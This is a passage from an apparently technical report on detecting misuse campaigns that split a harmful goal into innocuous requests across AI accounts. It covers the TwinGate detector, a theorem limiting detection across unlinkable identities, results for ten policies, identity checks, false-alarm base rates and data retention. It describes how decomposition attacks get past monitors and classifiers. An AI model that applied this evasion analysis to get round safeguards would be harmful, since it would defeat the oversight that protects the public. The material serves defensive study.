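Like Liao and colleagues, the researchers trained an encoder, a model that produces vectors, to group requests by intent instead of topic. During training, all the sub-requests of a harmful goal share one label, along with the original harmful request. For each harmful request with vector *z*, training reduces

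−log [exp(*z* · *z*⁺/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z* · *z*ⱼ/*τ*)]

where *z*⁺ is another request with the same label, the sum covers all the other requests in the training batch, and *τ* is a constant. The loss falls when *z* moves closer to *z*⁺ and further from the rest. Benign requests appear only in the sum, so training pushes harmful requests away from them but never pulls benign requests together. A version that also clustered the benign requests performed much worse.

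TwinGate uses this encoder alongside an ordinary one that it leaves unchanged. For each new request, it first uses the ordinary encoder to search for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision, which keeps common benign requests from forming suspicious clusters. Otherwise, it uses the trained encoder to find the earlier request with the most similar intent, and blocks the new request if the similarity passes a threshold.

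TwinGate needs only one similar earlier request to block a new one, and the earlier request can come from a different person. The first step of a new plan normally gets through because there is nothing to match it with. On average, TwinGate first intervened at request 2.65 of a harmful plan. Requiring two similar requests lowered recall from 77% to 73% and delayed the first block to request 3.4. Requiring three lowered recall to 51%.

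The data contain 3.62 million requests, including the sub-requests of about 8,700 harmful goals and 250,000 benign ones. On goals that it hadn't seen in training, TwinGate blocked at least one request for more than 76% of the harmful goals and blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10%. Attackers who had full knowledge of TwinGate and adapted to it succeeded at most 18% of the time, compared with about 99% without a defence.

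If errors were independent, a wrongful-block rate of 0.2% per request would give a user who sent 500 requests about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. The harmful goals also came from publicly available safety tests, and the same three models wrote the sub-requests for both training and testing. When the researchers left one model's sub-requests out of training, performance fell only slightly, but that model was closely related to one that remained.

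TwinGate handles over 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, but it needs a lot of memory. One processor with 40 GB of memory can store the vectors of about six million requests, which arrive in about an hour at that rate. The researchers reduce memory use by merging similar old requests into one entry. Detection held up well when the memory had room for a quarter of the traffic, but deteriorated at 15% and below. A slow campaign could therefore still last longer than the record covers unless the provider adds much more storage.

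### A limit on detection from request logs

Better encoders give limited help if an attacker's requests closely resemble those of honest users. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate the best performance any detector can achieve in that case.

A visible group is a set of requests that the provider can link using accounts and metadata. An access coalition is the party that can collect the answers and combine them. One coalition's requests can fall into many visible groups, and one visible group, such as a company account, can contain requests from several coalitions.

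Suppose three new accounts each ask for one piece of a program, and the three pieces together make a harmful tool. The accounts might belong to one person or to three strangers with harmless projects. If the provider's logs are identical in both cases, a detector that uses only those logs can't distinguish them. Embeddings, risk scores and checks of the model's answers don't help, because the system calculates them from the same requests.

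The question is then how many honest users the defender has to refuse in order to stop the attacker. A matched benign request is one that asks for a piece an attacker also needs. If the attacker tries each piece once, the lowest attack success that any defender can achieve is

attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

*B* is the average number of matched benign requests that the defender blocks during a campaign. *D* is the sum, over all harmful tasks, of the number of times benign users request each task's least requested piece. If benign users request a task's three pieces 40, 10 and 25 times, that task adds 10 to *D*.

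The formula follows from stopping each task in the way that blocks the fewest benign requests. A task fails if any piece is missing, so the defender needs to block only the piece with the fewest benign requests. Suppose there are *d* of these, all indistinguishable from the attacker's request. Blocking the attacker with probability *r* then also blocks an average of *d* × *r* benign requests. Over all tasks, this gives *B* = *D* × *r*, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − *r* = 1 − *B*/*D*.

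Sun, Zhao and colleagues apply this to 91 programming tasks with 365 pieces. If each piece has one matched benign request, each task adds 1 to *D*, so *D* = 91. Blocking 1% of the 365 benign requests gives *B* = 3.65, and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. Stopping every attack would require blocking 91 of the 365, or about 25%. With the 11,393 benign requests they collected, *D* is 1,998. Blocking 1% then leaves attack success at about 94%, and stopping every attack requires blocking 17.5% of them.

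These are percentages of the matched benign requests, which may be a small part of all traffic. If one benign request in 1,000 asks for such a piece, blocking a quarter of those requests affects 0.025% of all benign requests. A provider might accept that to prevent a serious weapons project. But it would be refusing people who have a legitimate need for the information. Blocking common steps, such as asking about a network, would affect a much larger share of users.

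The formula depends on four main assumptions:

- The attacker tries to get each piece only once.
- There is no other way to complete the task.
- Each matched benign request corresponds to a piece of only one task.
- Nothing the provider can observe distinguishes the attacker's request from the matched benign ones.

The third assumption makes defence look somewhat harder than it may be. When 80% of the pieces were shared between tasks, the share of matched benign requests refused in order to stop every attack fell from 17.5% to 13.4%, because one refusal could disrupt several tasks. The fourth assumption matters most, and real attackers often don't satisfy it. For example, the accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and schedules. The theorem therefore applies to a careful attacker who leaves no such traces. For that attacker, the result is strong because it holds even if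 the defender has unlimited computing power and knows exactly which piece each request provides.

### When honest users are recognisable

The limit is much less severe if honest users come from stable groups and the attacker uses new accounts. The defender can then choose one piece of each task and refuse each group's first request for it. If all the honest requests for each piece come from one established group, the defender refuses that group only once per task. This results in 91 refusals out of 11,393 requests, or about 0.8%, and stops every one-attempt attack from a new account. If every honest request also comes from a new group, the refusal rate returns to 17.5%.

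Most services would fall in between. Sun, Zhao and colleagues simulated many random groupings of the honest users and allowed the defender to refuse 1% of matched benign requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, with a 5th percentile of 36% and a 95th percentile of 91%. In general, letting attackers retry after a refusal removes most of the defender's advantage.

### Ten policies tested against unlinkable accounts

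Sun, Zhao and colleagues also tested ten policies on tasks that commercial models refuse when asked directly. To count as usable, a policy had to refuse no more than 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary background requests. The table shows results on the main test tasks, with one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
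| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor modelled on Brown and colleagues' | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a per-request classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger of neutral summaries, read by a language model | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier based on words and letters | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Language model given related requests and task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% |
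| Ledger of pieces recognised by similarity | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Ledger with perfect knowledge of the pieces | 0% | 22.3% |

The policies that met both limits stopped at most a few attacks. On 11 families of tasks that were new to the defences, 99 to 100% of attacks still succeeded against these policies.

The last row is the most informative because its policy doesn't depend on the quality of any model. The policy records every piece that anyone receives and refuses the request that would complete a task. It stops all the attacks but refuses 22.3% of matched benign requests, because it treats everyone as one group. With a separate record for each visible group, it refused no benign requests, but an attacker who used a new account for each piece always succeeded. A detector with data on which requests belonged to the same coalition would stop every attack without refusing any benign request.

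The other rows are weaker evidence about the methods they represent. The four policies with language-model judges all used a small two-billion-parameter model that read at most 400 characters of each request. The researchers also assigned the role of attacker at random among matched requests, so no detector could have found a reliable difference in the text. This fairly tests the theorem's worst case, but it doesn't estimate how often real campaigns are that hard to distinguish.

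It also explains the apparent conflict with Brown and colleagues' results. Their attacks left related evidence in several sessions, and most of their benign traffic involved other kinds of work. Clustering can help under those conditions, but it can't separate an attacker from honest users who make exactly the same requests.

TwinGate's result warrants particular caution because the test wasn't independent (Bowen Sun is the first author of both papers) and its conditions didn't favour TwinGate. At first, the encoders read only the first 64 tokens of each request, less than 5% of a typical one. After the researchers fixed this and two other faults, TwinGate could partly distinguish relevant requests from background traffic, with an AUC of 0.78. But nearly all relevant requests had similarity scores above 0.999, so no threshold blocked attacks within both limits. Thresholds that met only the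 limit for matched requests blocked 43 to 63% of ordinary traffic. The tasks were long programming requests, so TwinGate might do better on short questions like those in its own paper.

### Identity, payment and vetted access

Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest several ways to do better than the limit, including payments, reputation, restrictions on new accounts and reliable links between identities.

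Verified identity is the most direct way to link accounts. If each person can verify only one account, an attacker needs a new identity for every additional group. Anthropic says it is introducing identity and business checks for a few uses of Claude, through the company Persona. People who verify as individuals need a physical government photo ID. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who the user is. It isn't clear whether this would allow a search for the same person's other accounts, which a cross-session detector needs.

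Such checks require very sensitive data. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, this can include an image of the ID, its number, and the user's date of birth and photo. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates are concerned about AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people as a condition of access. It also reports that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age verification bill in April 2026 because of the privacy risks of submitting IDs and biometric data. People who lack suitable documents, or who have good reason to hide their identity from a company or government, could lose access altogether.

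A provider can reduce these harms by checking only users who want sensitive capabilities. ID Tech Wire suggests that Anthropic's checks will work selectively, though the company hasn't said how many users they will affect. Another option is privacy-preserving credentials, which could let someone prove that they hold only one account without revealing their name. Somebody trustworthy would still have to issue them.

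Payment data are less intrusive, since the provider already has them for paying customers. Anthropic used them to help link the DeepSeek accounts. But card data can link the wrong people, as described earlier, and requiring a card excludes people who can't get one.

Charging for new accounts affects large campaigns much more than small ones. At $20 per account, a distillation campaign with 24,000 accounts would pay $480,000, while an intruder who needs five would pay $100. The charge could make distillation noticeably more expensive without deterring a serious intruder, and it would burden a student more than either. Limiting requests from new accounts has a similar effect. If each new account can make 100 requests a day, a campaign needs 30,000 accounts to make 3 million requests a day.

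With vetted access, the provider offers a sensitive capability only to approved users, such as security teams that can document their work. This makes many honest users recognisable, which lowered the cost of defence from 17.5% to 0.8% in the example above. Vetting may exclude independent researchers and small organisations that can't easily prove what they do. It can also attract fraud. Anthropic says attackers most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups to set up fraudulent accounts, and that it has tightened verification for all three.

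Providers can also share evidence, since an attacker may use several companies' models. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Providers could sensibly start with the addresses of known proxy servers, which reveal much less about honest users than their prompts do.

None of these measures identifies everyone who receives an answer. A verified customer can resell access to hundreds of people while the provider records only one account. The provider could require resellers to attach a stable identifier for each of their customers, so that a detector could group requests by customer instead of by reseller. The identifiers wouldn't have to reveal any names, but a dishonest reseller could invent them.

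## False alarms, review and the data that must be kept

Any pattern that matches an attacker's requests will also match some honest users' requests. Before building a detector, a provider can estimate how often this will happen, and that rate limits how it can reasonably respond to an alarm.

### How often honest users complete a pattern by chance

Suppose a pattern needs one event of each of *k* types, in a fixed order, with the last at most *W* days after the first. An honest user produces these events independently and at random times, at average rates of *λ*₁ to *λ*ₖ a day. The user then completes the pattern by chance at an average daily rate of

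*λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × … × *λ*ₖ × *W*ᵏ⁻¹ / (*k* − 1)!

The first type of event occurs *λ*₁ times a day. In the *W* days after it, the user produces on average *λ*₂*W* events of the second type, *λ*₃*W* of the third, and so on, and multiplying these numbers gives the expected number of combinations. The *k* − 1 events in a combination can occur in (*k* − 1)! equally likely orders, only one of which matches the pattern.

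Take the pattern A, B, C again, and suppose the average user makes 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 requests of these types a day. With a one-day window, the rate is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 1² / 2 = 0.0005

matches per account per day, or 500 a day for every million accounts. A seven-day window multiplies this by 7², which makes 24,500 a day. Adding a fourth step with a rate of 0.05 would reduce the one-day figure to about 8 but the seven-day figure only to about 2,900, so extra steps help less when the window is long.

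He and colleagues derive a similar estimate for matches inside a fixed window. Their formula gives a result *k* times lower (about 167 a day in the one-day example) because the window's boundaries cut off the other matches.

All these figures count matches under skip-till-any-match. Skip-till-next-match would produce fewer, and sending one alert per account would reduce the number of alerts further.

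No choice of settings eliminates false alarms, though. Gwadera, Atallah and Szpankowski (2005) point out in *Reliable detection of episodes in event sequences* that a long enough sequence of events "will almost certainly contain any subsequence", so the alarm threshold has to depend on how often the pattern would occur anyway.

### Why real traffic is usually worse

The formula assumes that every user makes every type of request at the average rate. In practice, the types of request a user makes depend on their job. Suppose 10% of accounts belong to administrators, who make all the requests of types A, B and C. The averages across all accounts stay the same, but each administrator makes 2, 1 and 0.5 of these requests a day and completes the pattern 0.5 times a day. The 100,000 administrators produce 50,000 matches a day instead of 500. In general, if a fraction *f* of accounts makes all the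 requests, the number of matches is multiplied by 1/*f*ᵏ⁻¹.

The requests also cluster by project. An administrator may make no relevant requests for three weeks and then move a company to new servers in two days. All the steps then fall in one window, often in the same order as in an attack.

Clustering can also reduce the number of matches. If network engineers made all the A requests and office staff made all the C requests, nobody would complete the pattern. But people who write misuse patterns choose steps that belong to one kind of work, so one legitimate job will often include all of them.

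A provider can use the clustering by comparing administrators with other administrators. Gwadera's *Reliable identification of significant sets of episodes in event sequences* compares how often a pattern occurs in the monitored events with how often it occurs in a reference sequence. The reference is a model that predicts each event from the ones before it, so it can reflect the usual order of honest work. The pattern counts as significant only if its frequency would be very unlikely in the reference, so the method would still miss an attacker who behaves like a busy administrator.

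### Base rates

Suppose 100 of a million accounts are running misuse campaigns, and a detector has 80% recall and flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. It flags 80 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers.

A flag is 800 times as likely for an attacker as for an honest user, which is far stronger evidence than any detector in the earlier tests provided. But the odds that a user is an attacker start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 12.5.

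Better recall would hardly help, because even if a detector caught all 100 campaigns, only 9% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% of accounts instead would raise that share to 44%, and a rate of about 0.008% would raise it to half.

Axelsson made this argument about systems that look for intruders on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits such a system, and that the rate it needs may sometimes be too low to achieve.

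His warning still applies. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still have no clear understanding of what a "low" false alarm rate is, and argues that they should study false positives as closely as real detections. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a team that, while looking for malicious commands, got far more false positives than it expected and only later traced them to the base rate.

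That paper concludes that it is better to accept more false alarms and have analysts sift through them than to miss real attacks. This is reasonable advice for a company that monitors its own machines. For an AI provider, each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and may also mean that a stranger reads an honest customer's conversations.

### Choosing a threshold

A 7% chance that an account is malicious may be high enough to justify a review but far too low to justify a ban. In the example, reviewers would check 13.5 accounts for each campaign they found. At half an hour per account, that is about seven hours of work, a small effort if the campaign is an espionage operation. Automatic bans at the same threshold would remove 12 or 13 honest users for every attacker. A provider therefore needs a separate threshold for each action.

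Staffing also limits how many false alarms a provider can handle. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each alarm gets through 16 in an eight-hour day. Two or three reviewers can therefore handle 1,000 false alarms a month, but 1,000 a day would take 63. A false positive rate of "0.1% of accounts" could describe either case, so the rate should state the period it covers as well as the unit, which here is accounts.

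A provider can set the threshold to produce as many alarms as its reviewers can handle properly. It can then measure how many campaigns it misses at that threshold and decide whether to hire more reviewers or improve the detector.

Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly, or ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. For AI misuse, waiting helps only if the next signal adds new evidence, which a repeat from the same honest project would not. Waiting also gives a real attacker more time.

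### Measuring the result

Recall should be measured as the share of campaigns detected, because a detector that flags 500 events from one noisy campaign and misses nine quiet ones has good recall for events but has caught only one campaign in ten. Providers have few confirmed campaigns, so their estimates of recall will be imprecise. If a detector catches 16 of 20 campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall is about 58% to 92%.

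The confirmed campaigns include only those that somebody found. To estimate how many were missed, a provider can compare two detection methods. Suppose one finds 40 campaigns, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's campaigns, so if the methods are independent, it probably found about half of all campaigns, which makes about 60 in total. Together the two methods found 50, so about ten remain. Careful attackers tend to evade both methods, so the true number is probably higher. The provider can also have its own testers run mock campaigns in live traffic, which gives it a known total to measure against.

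Time to detection matters as much as recall. A provider should measure it in harmful steps completed as well as in hours, because an automated intruder can finish in an afternoon. The provider should leave missed campaigns out of the average and report them separately.

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high one for a particular group. If 1% of accounts belong to security teams, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of those and no others for investigation, its overall rate is only 0.1% of accounts. Tests therefore need to include benign work that resembles attacks, such as authorised security tests and server migrations. In CSTM-Bench, every detector flagged far more of the attack-like benign scenarios than of the plain ones.

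Measuring a low false positive rate also takes a lot of data from honest accounts. If a detector flags none of 3,000 honest accounts, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 honest accounts with no false alarms. A much smaller sample is enough to establish a higher rate, such as that of the online monitor described earlier, which refused at least 1.5% of benign conversations in its tests.

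Before a rule goes live, the provider can replay it over past logs, count the alarms and have reviewers check a sample. Honest users lose some privacy in this test but are not otherwise affected. The replay can also show which harmless activity causes most of the alarms. *FILTERING FALSE ALARMS* presents an algorithm that searches old logs for sequences of events that frequently end in an alert. If many false alarms follow the same steps of a standard migration tool, for example, the provider can add an exception for those steps. But an attacker who learns of the exception can imitate the tool, so the exception should depend on something hard to fake.

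*AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) describes an unplanned replay that Anthropic had to do in 2026. The company found that a classifier for biological risks had not run since May 2025 on a system through which some 50,000 contractors rated its models. Somebody had used a setting meant for internal tests, which turned off both the classifier's blocking and its logging, so there was no sign that it was missing. Because Anthropic had kept the 133 million conversations, it could scan them afterwards with Claude Sonnet 5. Staff checked 62 high-risk conversations by hand and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

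The scan was possible only because the text still existed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that the company had similar problems it didn't know about. One safeguard is to send harmless test events through every detector each day and check that they set off an alarm, since a lack of alarms could otherwise mean either that there was nothing to detect or that the detector had stopped working.

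### From an alarm to a decision

An automated second check can remove many false alarms before a person reads anything. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real campaigns from the earlier example and dismisses 90% of the honest accounts. Suppose human reviewers then keep 95% of the remaining campaigns and dismiss 98% of the remaining honest accounts.

| Stage | Campaigns left | Honest accounts left | Share that is real |
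|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's alarms | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| After the automated second look | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| After human review | 68 | 2 | 97% |

The second look reduces the number of cases reviewers have to read from 1,080 to 172, but it misses eight campaigns. These rates assume that the stages make errors independently. If the second look uses the same labels as the detector, it will mostly repeat the detector's errors, so it should use the original requests or other evidence, such as payments.

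During the review, the provider can slow the account down, block a single sensitive action or ask for an identity check. If the evidence suggests a stolen API key, the provider can ask the owner to replace the key instead of banning the account.

The three large US developers describe broadly similar processes, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) has the most detail on review. When automated systems flag a conversation or account, trained staff assess it in context, including "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or ban the user. A ban may cover the user's other accounts, and OpenAI also tries to stop the user from opening new ones. A false link between accounts could therefore extend one person's ban to somebody else. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) adds milder steps, such as warnings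 and limits on access, and says the choice depends partly on severity and past violations.

Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers its Gemini API, sets out escalating responses. The company may email the customer to understand the use, limit access temporarily, suspend it, or, as a last resort, close the account. Staff may manually review a project if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", which is at least a simple form of judging behaviour over time.

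Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during conversations, each a version of Claude that looks for a particular type of violation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It may warn, suspend or ban users, and it publishes totals twice a year. These come from its Transparency Hub, in the editions that Anthropic published in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026:

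| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the last period, Anthropic overturned about 0.4% of its bans. That would be the share of mistaken bans only if everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won. If the bans that weren't appealed were mistaken as often as those that were, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably between these two estimates, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

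None of these figures is a false positive rate, because calculating one would require the number of honest accounts. They also include bans for using Claude from unsupported regions and for other breaches of the terms, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by violation. We therefore can't tell whether successful appeals rose because detection of misuse got worse, the mix of violations changed or reviewers became more generous.

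### When to tell the police

OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In June 2025, its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity, and reviewers banned the account without referring it to the police. In February 2026, Canadian police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

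O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and under the new criteria it would have referred the account. O'Leary also disclosed that the suspect had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the suspect's name became public.

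Detection worked in this case, at least for the first account, and the failures came afterwards. A looser referral rule would probably catch more people like the suspect, but mass shootings are so rare that nearly all the additional people referred would be harmless. A police visit is also much harder to undo than an account suspension.

### How long providers keep the data

A detector can't use a window longer than the record it keeps, or replay a new rule over requests the provider has deleted. The retention limits below come from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the data policies of OpenAI and Google Cloud, and the Gemini API policy. Anthropic's exceptions for flagged chats come from its privacy pages for consumer plans and commercial products.

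| Service | How long it keeps prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos-class models | 30 days by default | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Up to 2 years | Classification scores for up to 7 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; nothing for approved zero-retention customers |
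| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | None listed |
| Google Cloud, ordinary monitoring | Up to 90 days, prompts only, after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Nothing for customers with a master agreement or an approved opt-out |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models | Up to 30 days | Opting out may be impossible |

These periods are long enough for some campaigns. Anthropic detected and investigated GTG-1002 within about 24 days of the first confirmed attack activity, so a 30-day log would have covered it. If an intruder waited five weeks between the first step and the last, the same log would no longer hold the first step when the last one happened.

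The condition for keeping data can matter more than how long it is kept. Ordinary monitoring on Google Cloud may store prompts for 90 days, the longest period in the table for unconfirmed suspicions, but only after a classifier has found something suspicious. If every step of a campaign looks harmless, there may be no log to search for the pattern. Anthropic's scores, which it keeps for seven years, have the same gap because they are for chats that its systems have already flagged.

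### Customers who don't want their data kept

Many businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models. It gave the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work, a pattern that is hard to recognise from any single prompt. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes Anthropic as expecting the change to be "unpopular".

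Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the policy as of November 2026: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic intends to move these businesses to a new system that keeps the data in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic there and send any flags to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers will now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

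OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safeguards for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing compares related interactions, using data that is either in the customer's storage or encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer can choose to share more to appeal.

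Both designs work well for a bank whose key has been stolen or whose employee is misusing the model. The bank's staff know who was working on what, so they can often resolve a false alarm faster than the provider could. The designs work much less well for a front company, because the people who receive the alert's details may be the attackers. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity, but its reviewers can't check whether the alert is right. A campaign spread over several customers would also leave its evidence in separate stores, and neither announcement explains how the system would combine it.

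OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after giving written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and review the content that its classifiers flag.

### The privacy objection

Reading several of a person's conversations reveals more than reading one. Someone might ask about a medical symptom on Monday, employment law on Wednesday and a new city on Friday. Together, the questions may reveal an illness and a plan to leave a job, neither of which the person has told anyone about. A stored history can also leak, or a government can obtain it through a legal demand.

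Most of the people affected will be innocent. In the base-rate example, the detector processes a million histories and exposes about 1,000 honest users to review to find 80 campaigns. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of systems that screen travellers, argues that false positives on this scale threaten people's rights to privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective legal remedy. It suggests that the EU's AI Act could require the makers of such systems to tell the organisations that use them how many false positives to expect.

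Providers can restrict who reads the data. Anthropic says by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under the new policy. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. These restrictions reduce casual snooping, but the provider still holds the text.

The provider could instead store labels and delete the text. Matching the pattern A, B, C requires only an account, a type and a time for each event. A join on hosts requires only checking whether two names are the same, so the provider can replace each name with a code computed using a secret key. If the codes were computed without a key, anyone who had them could guess common names and check them. Without the text, the provider can't relabel old requests when it improves the classifier or defines a new event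 type. Reviewers can't check whether a label was right, which makes the label errors described earlier much harder to correct, and a banned user has less evidence for an appeal. The labels may be sensitive too, such as one that records a question about a dangerous disease.

Aggregation protects privacy by showing analysts groups instead of individuals. Anthropic's Clio, for example, uses Claude to summarise conversations and cluster them, so that analysts can study the clusters without reading the conversations. This works well for finding a distillation campaign in which thousands of accounts make similar requests. But if analysts can only see clusters of, say, 50 or more accounts, they won't see an intruder who uses five. To act on a suspicious cluster, the provider also has to identify the accounts in it, which reduces that privacy.

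With short-lived state, the provider keeps the least data. The two stored times described earlier are enough to detect A, B, C within 24 hours, and the provider can delete them a day later. But it can't replay a new rule over data it never kept, and it misses slow campaigns. When an alarm goes off, a reviewer has little to read.

A provider could combine these by keeping labels for several months and text for a few days, and saving text for longer only when an account partly completes a pattern. But by the chance-match formula, with the rates used above, an honest account completes A and then B within a day 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a day, so the provider would save some text from about 40% of honest accounts every month. To protect most users, it would have to wait for a rarer event before saving text, such as the account using a payment card that a banned account has used, and by then it may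 already have deleted the text of the first steps.
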